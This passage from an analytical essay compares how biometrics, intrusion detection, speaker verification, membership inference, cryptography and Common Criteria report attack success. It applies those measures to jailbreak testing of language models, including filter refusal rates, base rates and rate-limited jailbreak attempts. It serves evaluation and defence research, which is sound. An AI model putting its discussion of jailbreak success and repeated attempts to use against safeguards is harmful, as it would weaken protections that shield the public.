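The formula looks like a comparison between morphs and honest travellers, but the ones cancel and leave a plain sum of two error rates. Scherhag and colleagues illustrated it with invented score distributions, including these three:

| Threshold | Morphs that match (MMPMR) | Genuine comparisons that match | FNMR | RMMR |
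|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 41% | 99% | 1% | 42% |
| Balanced | 3% | 96% | 4% | 7% |
| Very strict | 0% | 45% | 55% | 55% |

The very strict gate has the best MMPMR of the three but the worst RMMR, because it fails to recognise more than half of honest travellers.

In 2018 Gomez-Barrero and colleagues applied the same idea to presentation attacks, and *Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations* (2020) used it for impostors wearing makeup. The 2023 edition of the standard adopted it as the relative impostor attack presentation accept rate (RIAPAR):

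$$\text{RIAPAR}(\tau) = \text{IAPAR}(\tau) + \text{FRR}(\tau)$$

Both rates must come from the same threshold. Two of the standard's examples have the same figures as the table above, giving RIAPARs of 42% (41% + 1%) and 7% (3% + 4%). In a third, the threshold stops every attack but rejects 65% of genuine users, so the RIAPAR is 65% (0% + 65%).

FRR covers slightly more than FNMR because it also counts genuine users from whom the system never got a usable image. The two are equal when researchers test on stored photographs, as *TetraLoss* (2024) does for face recognition and morphs. The study reports RIAPAR at three thresholds, chosen so that the system would confuse two different people once in 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 comparisons. This is safer than searching the test data for the threshold with the lowest RIAPAR, which would make the system look better than it is.

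ISO/IEC requires testers to report RIAPAR, a sum of two error rates, in tests against impostors, but forbids them to report a combination of APCER and BPCER, such as their average. These rules are hard to reconcile, because an average of two rates is half their sum. In both cases, testers must publish the separate rates, which protects readers because they can ignore any combined figure.

### Real systems that looked secure

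Face-recognition systems have shown the pattern that RIAPAR is meant to expose, in which a method that resists attacks also rejects many genuine users. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* reviews studies in which printed photographs and replayed videos succeeded more than 90% of the time against all but a few methods. The most notable exception, a method based on inter-session variability, also resisted masks somewhat better, with an IAPAR of 65.7% when most other methods exceeded 78%. But in the test with photographs and videos, this method had a high false non-match rate at the same threshold, so some of its resistance may have come from poor recognition in general.

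The review suggests that systems that are better at recognising genuine users are also more vulnerable to fakes. This is plausible, because a good fake looks like the victim, and a system that can recognise someone in poor light or with a new haircut has to tolerate some differences in appearance. If so, ranking systems by IAPAR alone would favour those that reject genuine users most often.

Ferrara and colleagues faced the same problem with morphs. They set each of their four systems to a false match rate of 0.1%. Frontex, the EU's border agency, recommends that rate for automatic gates, along with a false non-match rate (FNMR) below 5%.

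| System | FNMR at the recommended threshold |
|---|---|
| ArcFace | 6.0% |
| Facenet | 27.5% |
| Dlib | 29.8% |
| VGG-Face | 31.4% |

ArcFace came close to the Frontex limit, but the other three rejected more than a quarter of genuine comparisons. Ferrara and colleagues write that these three systems would be unusable at a real border and that their rejections made the morphs look less dangerous. Only 1.3% of the morphs could fool all four systems, even with ten attempts, but this is weak evidence of how the morphs would do against four gates that a border agency would buy.

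They recommend testing morphs only on systems that meet the Frontex requirements and recognise people about equally well. The tester thus sets a limit on false rejections in advance and disregards the results of any system that exceeds it, instead of adding false rejections to the success rate.

### What a sum can and cannot tell apart

RIAPAR handles the gates from the first section well. The table uses the same invented figures, with 100 attacks and 1,000 legitimate users.

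| Gate | IAPAR | FRR | RIAPAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax threshold | 20% | 1% | 21% |
| Strict threshold | 2% | 15% | 17% |
| Better camera | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Locked | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Lottery that admits 2% of visitors | 2% | 98% | 100% |

The locked gate and the lottery both have a RIAPAR of 100%, as does any other gate whose decisions don't depend on who is in front of it, including one that is always open. A gate like this admits the same share $q$ of users and attackers, so its IAPAR is $q$, its FRR is $1-q$, and the two add up to 1. A RIAPAR below 100% therefore means that the gate distinguishes users from attackers to some extent. On the ROC curve, the gap between the RIAPAR and 100% is the vertical distance between the diagonal and the gate's operating point.

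This doesn't carry over to morphs. A gate that decided by coin toss, without comparing faces, would reject half of the honest travellers. A morph has to get two people through, so a quarter of morphs would succeed. The gate's RMMR would be 50% + 25% = 75%, which is better than the locked gate's 100%.

The more serious problem is that the sum gives both errors the same weight. A gate that accepts 1% of attacks and rejects 5% of users has a RIAPAR of 6%, and so does one that accepts 5% of attacks and rejects 1% of users. The first would suit a weapons store and the second a gym, but a buyer who saw only the RIAPAR could not tell them apart.

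A lower RIAPAR is not always an improvement. In the table, the strict threshold has a lower RIAPAR than the lax one because it lets through 18 fewer attacks in every hundred and rejects only 14 more legitimate attempts in every hundred. But at the office described earlier, with ten attacks among a million legitimate visits, the strict threshold would lead to about 78,000 more false rejections for each extra attack it stopped.

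To see what weights the sum implies, let $A$ be the number of attacks and $U$ the number of legitimate visits, and let $c_A$ and $c_U$ be the harm done by one successful attack and one false rejection. The total harm is

$$c_A \times A \times \text{IAPAR} + c_U \times U \times \text{FRR}$$

Minimising RIAPAR minimises this total only if $c_A A = c_U U$, that is, if one successful attack does as much harm as $U/A$ false rejections. This ratio is 100,000 for the office, and would be nine for a site where one visitor in ten is an attacker. Few operators' own estimates of the relative harm would happen to match these ratios. Researchers in speaker verification, who identify people by voice, use cost functions that let the tester state such weights explicitly.

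RMMR and RIAPAR describe a system under attack and are poor measures of the attack itself. *Towards minimizing efforts for Morphing Attacks* (2023) uses RMMR as one of its measures of how dangerous a new set of morphs is. This is harmless on a single system, because adding the same FNMR to every set of morphs doesn't change their ranking, but comparisons across systems can mislead. Scherhag and colleagues' very strict gate has an RMMR of 55% even though no morph succeeded, while the lax gate has an RMMR of 42% with a success rate of 41%.

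### Many attempts and many gates

Someone with a morphed passport may travel through several countries, whose gates come from different makers. MMPMR covers only one system at a time, so Ferrara and colleagues proposed a table of success rates, which they called the morphing attack potential (MAP). The entry in row $r$ and column $c$ is the share of morphs for which each contributor matches in at least $r$ attempts on at least $c$ systems. These are some of their results with ten attempts per person and four systems:

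| Matching attempts needed | At least 1 system | At least 2 | At least 3 | All 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 39.6% | 16.8% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| 5 of 10 | 23.4% | 6.8% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 10 of 10 | 7.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The top left figure is the most favorable to the attacker, because it is a best-of-K rate over both attempts and systems. The formula doesn't even require the same system to accept both people, so a morph counts if it matches the accomplice only on ArcFace and the criminal only on Dlib. The bottom right figure counts only morphs that succeed on every attempt against every system. The top left figure is relevant to someone who has to cross one border once, while the bottom right is relevant to someone who needs to rely on a passport for years.

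Which attack looks better can depend on which number from this table is reported. When Ferrara and colleagues compared two morphing methods, C02 did better with one matching attempt on one system (51.6% to 38.2%), but C05 did better with one matching attempt on all four systems (1.9% to 0.9%). The last two percentages correspond to about 26 of 1,359 morphs for C05 and 6 of 700 for C02, so the reversal could be due to chance, but C05 also leads at almost every higher number of attempts.

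In August 2025, ISO/IEC made this table the basis of a separate standard, ISO/IEC 20059, *Methodologies to evaluate the resistance of biometric systems to morphing attacks*. Di Domenico, Franco and colleagues describe MAP as the standard's recommended method in *Arc2Morph* (2026). The standard also includes a weighted average that reduces the table to one figure and two curves that summarise its rows and columns.

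MAP leaves out false rejections. *Morphing Attack Potential* explains that including them would have made MAP too complicated, and mentions them as a possible extension. It also acknowledges that an MMPMR may mislead if the systems differ in how well they recognise people, and reports that morphing tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later confirmed this. Anyone who publishes a MAP table should therefore publish each system's FNMR beside it, as Ferrara and colleagues did. Without those four figures, readers could not have known that three of the systems were unusable.

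### Catching morphs without accusing applicants

Passport offices can also look for morphs when someone applies. ISO/IEC 20059 uses two error rates for morph detectors. The morphing attack classification error rate (MACER) is the share of morphs the detector misses, and the bona fide sample classification error rate (BSCER) is the share of genuine photographs it flags.

The BSCER has to be very low, because nearly all applicants are honest. Suppose an office receives a million applications a year, of which 100 contain morphs. A detector with a BSCER of 1% would flag about 10,000 honest applicants. Even if it caught 90 of the morphs, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct, and the officials checking them would soon expect every alarm to be false. A BSCER of 0.1% would produce a more manageable 1,000 or so false alarms. A detector's MACER at a BSCER of 5% or 10% would be of little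 use to this office.

The detector may also get credit for catching morphs that would never have worked. Researchers produce morphs automatically and in bulk, while a real attacker can spend weeks on one picture. Many of the researchers' morphs have visible shadows around the eyes or combine two people who look nothing alike. Scherhag and colleagues warned that such morphs make attacks look weaker and detectors look better than they are.

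The 2025 standard includes a version of MACER that can exclude the weakest of these by counting only morphs from a chosen cell of the MAP table. If 100 of 1,000 test morphs can fool at least two systems, and a detector misses 50 morphs, including 40 of those 100, its MACER is 5% over all the morphs but 40% over the 100. Empty jailbreaks, where the model answers but the answer is useless, raise a similar problem, except that here the ineffective attacks make the defense look better.

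### Certification and other laboratories

A certifier has to turn error rates into a pass or a fail. Separate limits on attack success and false rejections work better for this than a limit on RIAPAR, because they don't let a product offset a high attack success rate with a low false rejection rate. The limit on attack success can apply to each species, so that a product like System 1, which is vulnerable to one species, fails however good its average is.

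When each species has its own limit, a test with too few presentations can fail a product that meets every limit. Suppose a certifier tests ten species 100 times each and fails a product if any species succeeds in more than 10% of presentations. A product on which every species has a true success rate of 8% should pass. It has about an 82% chance of passing on any one species, but only about a 14% chance of passing on all ten, if the results are independent. With 1,000 presentations per species, its chance of passing on all ten would rise to about 90%.

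The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes passwordless login, certifies biometric products such as fingerprint readers in phones. The revision history of its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) shows how the alliance dealt with some of these problems while drafting its rules in 2017. It limited attempts to five and raised the number of people in presentation attack tests from four to ten. When laboratories tested a type of biometric that the rules did not cover, they had to get their choice of species approved, which makes it harder to choose easy ones. The alliance also added an optional section on self-attestation, which lets a maker vouch for its own false rejection figure.

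ISO/IEC warns that however carefully a laboratory works, another may not be able to reproduce its error rates for attack detection. One reason is the number of possible fakes. A fake fingerprint's thickness, moisture, age, temperature and mixture of materials all affect the result, as does the way the attacker presses it on the sensor. Testers could easily define tens of thousands of species, or types of fake, from existing materials. Testing them properly would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and the results would not apply to the next new material. An experienced tester may also succeed with a recipe that failed for somebody else. ISO/IEC therefore treats any APCER above zero only as proof that a species can work.

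False rejection rates are more stable than attack success rates. A laboratory can recruit a representative group of users, and a second group of the same kind should give similar results. RIAPAR therefore adds a fairly reliable number, the FRR, to an unreliable one, the IAPAR. If two laboratories test the same phone and both report an FRR of 3%, but one finds an IAPAR of 2% and the other 12%, their RIAPARs will be 5% and 15%. That difference may be due entirely to the quality of the fake fingers each laboratory made.

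## What intrusion detection, privacy research, cryptography and product certification require

RIAPAR adds two error rates and does not account for how rare attacks are. Rarity is the main difficulty for people who defend computer networks, because they have to find a few break-ins among enormous amounts of harmless activity.

### One real alarm in a thousand

An intrusion detection system monitors a network and raises an alarm when activity looks like an attack. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) pointed out that whoever answers the alarm needs to know how likely it is to be real. That likelihood depends on both the detector and the base rate, which is the share of all activity that is an attack.

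Suppose one request in 100,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless requests. In 100,000 requests it will probably catch the one attack, but it will also flag about 1,000 harmless requests, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. In general, if $b$ is the base rate, TPR the share of attacks flagged and FPR the share of harmless requests flagged, Bayes' theorem gives

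$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{b \times \text{TPR}}{b \times \text{TPR} + (1-b) \times \text{FPR}}$$

Catching 100% of attacks instead of 99% would barely change the share of alarms that are real here, but cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.001% would raise that share to about half.

In Axelsson's example, a small office network writes a million log records a day and has two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. The base rate is therefore 2 in 100,000 records.

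| Attacks caught | False alarm rate | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001% | about 67% |
| 70% | 0.001% | 58% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 2% |

He wanted at least half the alarms to be real. There were no experiments on how network operators react to false alarms, so he relied on studies of people who run power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most operators would lose all trust in an alarm that was wrong half the time.

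The same arithmetic can make a useless detector look reliable. If one request in 100,000 is an attack, a detector that never raises an alarm misses every attack, yet 99.999% of the requests it accepts are harmless.

Most requests to AI systems are presumably harmless too, so an AI attack report could state how many of a defence's refusals would be correct at a given base rate. Anthropic's final filters, described earlier, refused 0.05% of traffic, or 50 requests per 100,000. If one request in 100,000 was a real attempt to get help with a weapon, at most one of the 50 refusals was correct, and if 20 were, at most 20 refusals were correct.

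Anthropic's system can reach such a low refusal rate without a single near-perfect detector because its first check passes only about 5.5% of traffic to the filter. The filter therefore refuses roughly 1% of the traffic it receives.

The base rate is the weak point in this calculation. Axelsson assumed a steady two intrusions a day, but jailbreak attempts may surge when somebody posts a new jailbreak online, and one persistent attacker can send thousands of requests. The tester also has to choose whether to count requests, conversations or accounts. Since nobody knows the base rate in advance, it is safer to publish the two error rates and calculate what share of alarms would be real at several base rates.

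An AI filter also often refuses a request without anyone investigating. False alarms then burden the users whose harmless requests are refused, rather than tiring an operator.

### Common mistakes in testing detectors

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), Arp, Quiring and colleagues checked 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for ten common mistakes. Every paper made at least three of them. At least 90% of the papers used data that to some degree did not represent the real problem, and more than half used unsuitable performance measures, tested only in the laboratory or assumed an unsuitable threat model.

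Neglecting the base rate is one of the ten. In their example, a detector catches 99% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate, as above, but there is one attack for every 100 harmless events. It then raises about 100 false alarms for every 99 real ones. Depending on how common attacks are where it is installed, about half of the same detector's alarms may be real, or only one in 1,000. Of 49 authors who answered a survey, 77% agreed that security papers often neglect the base rate, but only 46% thought the mistake was easy to avoid.

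An experiment with Android apps shows that poorly chosen test data can make a detector look better than it is. Arp and colleagues combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app markets. They then repeated the test with malicious apps taken only from Google Play.

| DREBIN detector | Malware from Chinese markets | Malware from Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.4% | 98.0% |
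| Malicious apps missed | 3.6% | 15.4% |
| Alarms that are real | 96.8% | 93.0% |

Accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, while the share of malicious apps missed more than quadrupled. The web address of Google Play was one of the features the detector relied on most to recognise harmless apps, so it had partly learned to tell app stores apart. Even the 93.0% share of alarms that were real was that high largely because one in eleven apps in the test was malicious. With the same error rates and one malicious app in 1,000, about 12% of the alarms would be real.

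A test of a jailbreak detector can go wrong in the same way if the attacks come from a research collection and the harmless requests from ordinary chats. The detector may learn to recognise the researchers' style. To check this, a tester could include harmless requests written in the style of the attacks, and attacks written like ordinary chats.

Arp and colleagues also call for tests against adaptive attackers. Such tests matter at least as much for language models, where rewording an attack takes almost no effort.

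### Putting a price on each mistake

Researchers in speaker verification, the checking of callers' identities by voice, include both the base rate of fakes and the harm of each mistake in the score. Before 2018 they ranked fake-voice detectors by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of genuine voices wrongly flagged. *t-DCF* (2018) proposed replacing it with a cost function because the equal error rate measured the detector in isolation and ignored how common fakes were.

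The tandem detection cost function (t-DCF) covers a detector of fakes and a speaker verifier working together. For each kind of caller, it multiplies how common they are, the cost of a mistake and how often the two systems make it, then adds up the results. *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* (2020) emphasises that testers have to set the first two figures in advance. If the verifier stays the same, the whole function reduces to two terms, as *Audio Spoofing Verification using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks by Transfer Learning* (2020) shows:

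$$\text{t-DCF} = C_1 \times P_{\text{miss}} + C_2 \times P_{\text{fa}}$$

Here $P_{\text{miss}}$ is the share of genuine voices the detector rejects and $P_{\text{fa}}$ is the share of fakes it accepts. The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the chosen costs and base rates and on the verifier's own errors. A fake that the verifier would have stopped anyway adds nothing to the cost, so catching weak fakes does little to lower it.

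The t-DCF works only for systems with two separate parts. Shim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *a-DCF*, proposed a version for systems of any design. Using the notation of *Optimizing a-DCF for Spoofing-Robust Speaker Verification* (2024) in simplified form, it is

$$\text{a-DCF} = C_{\text{miss}}\,\pi_{\text{tar}}\,P_{\text{miss}} + C_{\text{non}}\,\pi_{\text{non}}\,P_{\text{non}} + C_{\text{spf}}\,\pi_{\text{spf}}\,P_{\text{spf}}$$

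The three terms cover rejected customers, accepted impostors who use their own voices, and accepted fakes. In each term, $C$ is the cost of one mistake, $\pi$ is the share of calls from that type of caller, and $P$ is the error rate.

Suppose a telephone bank can run its system at a lax or a strict setting. Impostors using their own voices make 1% of the calls. The bank considers letting in an impostor or a fake ten times as bad as rejecting a customer.

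| | Lax | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Customers rejected | 1% | 4% |
| Impostors accepted | 1% | 0.2% |
| Fakes accepted | 20% | 5% |
| Cost per 1,000 calls if 1% are fakes | 30.8 | 44.4 |
| Cost per 1,000 calls if 5% are fakes | 110.4 | 62.8 |

One unit of cost is one rejected customer. At the lax setting with 1% fakes, the bank rejects 9.8 of its 980 customers, the impostors who get in add 1 unit, and the fakes that get in add 20. The lax setting is better until the share of fakes reaches about 1.9%, above which the strict setting is better. RIAPAR, by contrast, is 21% for the lax setting and 9% for the strict one, whatever the share of fakes.

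An AI attack report could publish such a crossover point for two filter settings. An operator would then only need to know whether the attack rate is above or below that point, which is easier than knowing the exact rate. She would also have to put a number on how bad she thinks each kind of mistake is, which others could then dispute.

But attackers' share of the traffic isn't fixed. If the bank chooses the lax setting because fakes are rare, criminals may notice and send more. Costs are also harder to agree on for language models. A bank can estimate what it loses to an impostor, but the harm from answering a question about nerve agents might be nothing or a massacre. If the massacre is assigned a large enough cost, minimizing the expected cost will mean refusing nearly everything, and the result will depend almost entirely on a number that nobody can check.

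The t-DCF also assumes that the detector's and the verifier's errors are independent, so it multiplies their error rates. This assumption may fail, because a very good fake might fool both. For the same reason, a tester who wants to know how often attacks get past both a chatbot's filter and its safety training has to test the two together instead of multiplying the separate success rates.

### Few false accusations

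Privacy researchers study attacks in which the attacker's mistakes matter. In a membership inference attack, the attacker has a record, such as a person's medical scan, and tries to find out whether a developer trained a model on it. If all the scans in the training data came from cancer patients, learning that the scan was among them would reveal the person's diagnosis.

Researchers used to summarise these attacks by their accuracy on equal numbers of members (records in the training data) and non-members. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, compare two imaginary attacks to show what this hides:

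- Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about the rest.
- Attack B has a 50.05% chance of being right about any user.

Both have an accuracy of 50.05%. Attack B is practically useless, but attack A completely exposes one user in 1,000.

A simple real attack has the opposite problem, because its accuracy looks impressive but it reveals little about which examples were in the training data. Models usually make smaller errors on examples they have trained on, so the attack guesses "member" whenever the error is small enough. Against an image classifier trained on 25,000 pictures, with another 25,000 as non-members, it was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of pictures with the smallest errors, where it should have been most confident, it was right only 48% of the time. It was always right about the 1% with the largest errors, which were all non-members.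 The attack could therefore confidently identify some non-members but no members.

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the share of members an attack identifies at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and the full ROC curve on a logarithmic scale. They reject the area under the curve (AUC) as a summary because more than half of it comes from false positive rates too high to be useful to an attacker. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the simple attack identified 0% of the members.

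They also developed a stronger attack, LiRA:

1. The attacker trains many models of his own, some with the record in question and some without it.
2. He measures each model's error on the record and fits one bell curve to the models that saw it and another to those that didn't.
3. He measures the target model's error on the record and checks which curve makes that error more likely.

LiRA identified ten times as many members of the training set as earlier attacks at low false positive rates. Such an attack can be dangerous even if its average accuracy is close to chance. If it flags 1% of the members and 0.1% of an equal number of non-members, ten of every eleven people it flags are members, but its accuracy is about 50.5%.

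Rezaei and Liu (2020) had made a similar criticism in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*. They wrote that studies reported accuracy, precision and recall for members but left out false alarm rates high enough to make the attacks impractical.

*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested LiRA on language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, which required training more than 4,000 models. Under ordinary training conditions, the AUC never reached 0.7 and did not rise steadily with model size. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for one with about a billion. Repeating the training data made more difference. Training a small model twice on half as much data, instead of once on the full amount, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

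Despite Carlini and colleagues' objection, Hayes and colleagues use AUC as their main measure because it is hard to show results for many false positive rates in one picture. They also plot the share of members identified at several fixed false positive rates. They note that at very low rates, the result can change a lot if a few examples are classified differently. A tester with 25,000 non-members can't measure a false positive rate of 0.001% in a single test, because that rate would equal only 0.25 false positives.

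*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports results at fixed false positive rates of 10% and 1%. In one experiment, twelve attacks identified between 0.8% and 5.3% of the members at the 1% false positive rate, where random guessing would identify 1%. With equal numbers of members and non-members, about 84% of those the best attack identified as members would be members.

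Privacy researchers and network defenders disagree about how to present such results. Arp and colleagues prefer precision, the share of alarms that are real, because it shows the burden on whoever investigates them. Carlini and colleagues prefer the two error rates because precision depends on how common training-set members are, which is often unknown. A tester can follow both recommendations by publishing the error rates and calculating precision for a stated base rate.

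An unreliable jailbreak is much more useful than an unreliable membership attack such as B, because the jailbreaker can usually see whether the attack worked and try again if it didn't. An unreliable jailbreak may be of little use to someone who can't tell whether it really worked, such as an amateur with a plausible but possibly wrong recipe for a poison. That person is in a position more like the membership attacker's.

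### Advantage over guessing

Carlini and colleagues define membership inference as a game of a kind that cryptographers use. A referee trains a model and tosses a coin. Depending on the result, he hands the attacker either an example from the training data or a fresh one, and the attacker guesses which it is. Anyone can win half the time by guessing, so cryptographers count only what the attacker achieves beyond that, his advantage:

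$$\text{advantage} = 2 \times P(\text{correct guess}) - 1 = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

The simple attack with 60% accuracy has an advantage of 20%. Attacks A and B both have an advantage of 0.1%, so advantage alone doesn't distinguish them any better than accuracy does. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) shows this with real attacks. At one setting, an attack had an advantage of about 25%, but only 58% of the records it flagged were members. A variant tuned to produce few false positives had an advantage of 1.2%, and 93% of the records it flagged were members.

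Cryptographers avoid the problem by demanding a minute advantage. They also state it together with the attacker's budget, usually his computing time and the number of queries he may make. A typical claim is that no attacker who runs for time $t$ and makes at most $q$ queries has an advantage greater than $\epsilon$. (In cryptography this letter has nothing to do with the perturbation budget.)

Without the budget, the claim would usually be false, because an attacker with unlimited time can break an ordinary cipher 100% of the time by trying every key. A 128-bit key has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values, so an attacker who tried a trillion keys a second for a century would have roughly one chance in 100 million billion of finding the right one. If $\epsilon$ is that small, the difference between attacks A and B hardly matters, because an attack that exposed even one user in a billion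 would have a success rate above $\epsilon$.

False rejections don't appear in such a claim because cryptographers deal with them separately. They first require that the right key open the message always or almost always, then ask how well an attacker can do without the key. A cipher that destroyed every message would be perfectly secret but would fail the first requirement.

AI testers can borrow the budget and the comparison with a baseline. For a jailbreak, the natural baseline is simply repeating the request, as Chouldechova and colleagues propose. The best jailbreak of Llama 2 described earlier had a success rate of 88%, about five percentage points above the 83% for repetition, although different judges scored the two.

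A cryptographic security bound covers every attacker within a given budget, including those using methods nobody has thought of, provided some mathematical problem is as hard as it seems. For language models, there is generally no such problem on which to base a proof, so a measured success rate is only a lower bound on what attackers with the same budget could achieve.

### Rating the effort

Product certifiers don't have proofs either, so they rate the effort each successful attack required. Common Criteria (2022), an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, scores an attack on five factors. The table shows some of the possible ratings.

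| Factor | No points | Some points | Most points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out | Up to a day: 0 | Up to a month: 4 | Over six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Expert: 6 | Several kinds of expert: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3 | Known to very few people: 11 |
| Access | Unlimited: 0 | Moderate: 4 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 | Several kinds of custom-made equipment: 9 |

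The total gives the attack potential needed: up to 9 points is Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. A product that claims to resist attackers of High potential fails if a single attack rated at 21 points succeeds. To show that a product fails, the evaluator therefore needs only one successful attack rated at or below the level the product claims to resist, and doesn't need an attack success rate.

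The Common Criteria manual illustrates this with a terminal protected by a numerical code of at least four digits. The digits must all differ and must not form a sequence such as 3456, which leaves 5,026 possible four-digit codes. The terminal locks for an hour after six wrong guesses, but the count returns to zero every five minutes. An attacker can therefore make five guesses every five minutes, or 60 an hour, without locking it. On average, the attacker needs 2,513 guesses, which take about 42 hours. A layman with ordinary equipment can do this, and the manual gives the attack one point, far too few for the terminal to be certified at any level.

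The same calculation would be useful for an AI system with a limit on requests. If each jailbreak attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, an attacker limited to 60 attempts an hour needs about 17 hours on average. Those 17 hours add no points for time, so the attack gets the same time score as one that works at once. A system with a one-shot success rate of 0.1% may therefore have little protection, unless the operator notices the failures and closes the account, which would make access more difficult and add points.

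Considering access would fill a gap in AI testing. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) observe in *FRAME* that existing evaluations of attacks on machine learning focus on technical robustness and overlook practical matters such as how an organisation has deployed the system.

Some of the scheme's other assumptions suit AI less well. Suppose an expert spends a month finding a jailbreak using only public information and an ordinary account. The jailbreak scores 4 points for time and 6 for expertise, which makes it Enhanced-Basic. Once she posts it online, anyone can copy it within a minute, and its score drops to zero. Common Criteria recognises that freely distributed tools reduce the expertise an attack needs, but a certificate issued before the post would still show the old rating. Language models can also supply expertise, as in PAIR, where one model rewords prompts for the attacker.

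Smartcard evaluators rate finding an attack and carrying it out separately, according to GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices. Separate ratings would suit jailbreaks, which are often hard to discover and trivial to repeat. The smartcard scheme, set out in *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025) from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, also groups point totals into different bands from the general scale. If the easiest successful attack on a product scores 21 points, the product resists Moderate attackers on the general scale but only Enhanced-Basic ones on the smartcard scale. A total therefore means little unless the reader knows which scale the evaluator used.

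The points are a matter of judgement. Common Criteria describes its values as "not mathematically proven" and lets certifiers adjust them for different technologies. Its basic model leaves out luck, although attacks on language models often succeed or fail by luck. The standard also doesn't convert an attacker's motivation into a probability of attack, because this is difficult except at the extremes. A buyer can therefore learn from a rating how hard an attack is, but not how often to expect one.

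A draft European standard for the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, *prEN 18282*, covers adversarial examples and offers objective criteria for deciding whether a defence is adequate. Certifiers of biometric products have gone further in combining effort with error rates. ISO/IEC's *Information security* (2020) applies Common Criteria to the detection of fake faces and fingers. It sets maximum error rates and minimum test sizes for routine tests, and has a separate rating of attack potential for the fakes that evaluators devise to break the product.

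## Whether every success rate needs a paired cost

Biometric laboratories, cryptographers and product certifiers seldom report an attack's success by itself. They put something beside it, such as the share of honest users rejected, a limit on the attacker's computing time or a rating of his effort. Such a figure is a paired cost, meaning a measure of what somebody spent to get a success rate, taken at the same settings as the rate. The argument for requiring one in every report of an attack on AI runs as follows:

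1. Researchers offer an attack success rate (ASR) as evidence that a system is safer or an attack is stronger.
2. The attacker or the defender could have moved the rate by spending something else, such as refused users, image quality or extra attempts.
3. Readers who can't see the spending can't tell whether somebody improved the technology or only paid for a better number.
4. Every success rate should therefore come with a paired cost.

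The first three steps hold for most published rates. The exceptions are useful because they help to settle which cost belongs beside which rate.

### Counting successes and claiming superiority

Suppose a new jailbreak succeeds on 65% of requests and an older one on 40%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* distinguishes the claim that the judge accepted more of the new jailbreak's attempts, which describes the test and is beyond dispute, from the claim that the new jailbreak is better, which is an evaluation. Similarly, a doctor who knew that more patients survived on a new drug would still ask about side effects, price and access before calling it better.

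An attack success rate reported only as a description therefore needs no paired cost. This exception rarely applies, because most people who publish a success rate want readers to conclude something from it.

A single demonstrated break is a better exception. A researcher who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent has proved that it can happen, and there is no success rate to pair with a cost. With language models, though, the possibility is seldom in doubt. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical finding that if a model has any chance of misbehaving in some way, there are prompts that will make it do so. People therefore mostly learn from a new break how little effort it took. An amateur's ten-minute jailbreak and one that took a team of experts six months prove the same thing about the model, but a developer would respond to them very differently. The proof doesn't depend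 on the effort, but a certifier who fails a product on one successful attack still has to rate the effort behind it.

### When the system cannot refuse

A program that reads handwritten digits has to answer every time, so it has no false rejections, but defending it usually makes it less accurate on ordinary images. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. They list eleven papers whose defences increased the number of mistakes on ordinary images, which makes those defences worse than no defence against this attack.

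How much accuracy is worth giving up depends on how often attackers turn up. If they supply a share $a$ of the images, and every mistake does equal harm, the figure to maximise is

$$(1-a) \times \text{ordinary accuracy} + a \times \text{robust accuracy}$$

The figures below are invented.

| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best choice if attackers supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95% | 0% | under 10% of images |
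| Strong defence | 90% | 45% | over 10% of images |
| Weak defence | 92% | 10% | never |

Whatever share of the inputs are attacks, either the undefended classifier or the strong defence does better than the weak defence. The weak defence would still look respectable on a Pareto plot, because it beats the undefended classifier on attacked images and the strong defence on ordinary ones. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a plot of three real models that shows the same pattern. One defended model was worth using only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs, and another was never the best choice. Gilmer and colleagues ask anyone whose defence loses accuracy on ordinary inputs to argue that the loss is tolerable, which amounts to asking for a paired cost.

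Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, disagrees with part of this in a passage under his own name. His colleagues think that a classifier which makes more mistakes can only be easier to attack. He replies that the number of mistakes matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them on other models, so he thinks a defence could lower ordinary accuracy and still make the system harder to attack. But he also wants researchers to choose the balance between ordinary accuracy and resistance to attack by imitating the conditions in which people will use the model, which requires measuring both.

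### Which cost could have changed

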